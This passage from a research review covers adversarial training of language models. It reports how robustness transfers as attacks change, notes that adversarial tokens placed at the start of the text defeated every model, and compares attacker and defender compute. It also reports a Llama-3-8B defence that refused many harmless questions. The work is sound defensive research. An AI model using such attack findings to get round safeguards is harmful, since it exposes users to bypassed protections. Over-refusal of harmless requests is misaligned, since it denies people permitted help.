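The effect of size on transfer depended on what changed about the attack:

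| Change from training to test | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice as many search steps | Robustness transfers at every size |
| A different, weaker search method | Transfers at every size, in proportion to robustness against the training attack |
| From random tokens to gradient-guided search | Smaller models benefit more |
| Added tokens 90% of the way through the text | Larger models transfer better, and some small ones stop improving |
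| Added tokens at the start of the text | No size transfers reliably |

Moving the same kind of attack from the end of the text to the beginning therefore defeated every model. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models can withstand a greater change in the attack, but only up to a point. Robustness also depends on the task, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model withstood attacks at the 90% position on spam detection but not on the harder task of choosing the less harmful of two conversations.

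For any one model size, an attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing computation more slowly than the defender did. The defender's disadvantage was greater against attacks new to the model. It shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, although none of their models had reached that point.

### Image findings that remain untested

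Howe and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Fu and Wang report results only for attacks on unseen examples, so none of them measures the robust generalisation gap.

A little evidence suggests that robust overfitting does not occur in language models. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) tracked a text classifier during adversarial training and found that robust accuracy tended to rise slowly with more epochs. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, attacks on validation examples also became steadily less successful with more rounds. But their longest runs with the main attack had 60 rounds of 1,000 examples, equivalent to three passes through the 20,000 training examples. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs, so robust overfitting had far more time to develop.

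Reweighting hard examples seems to work differently in text. In one study of image classifiers, giving them less influence reduced overfitting. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives them more influence, with weights proportional to exp(L/c), where L is an example's loss and c is a positive number that changes during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when c is 1 and 55% when c is 10. For Mistral-7B, this weighting lowered the average attack success rate of one continuous method from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, another version reached 0% but answered only 65% of harmless questions. These results come from 40 harmful requests and don't show how robustness changed during training, so they don't directly contradict the image study.

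None of these studies makes a controlled comparison of architectures. The adversarially trained models are transformers, and those from different families also differ in their training data and earlier safety training, so comparisons between Llama and Qwen don't isolate the effect of architecture. The studies also don't test whether sparse weights, activation functions, normalisation, flat minima or weight averaging affect the gap in language models. A fair test would involve pretraining two architectures of similar size on the same text, training both against the same attack, and reporting how often the attack succeeds on training prompts and on new ones.
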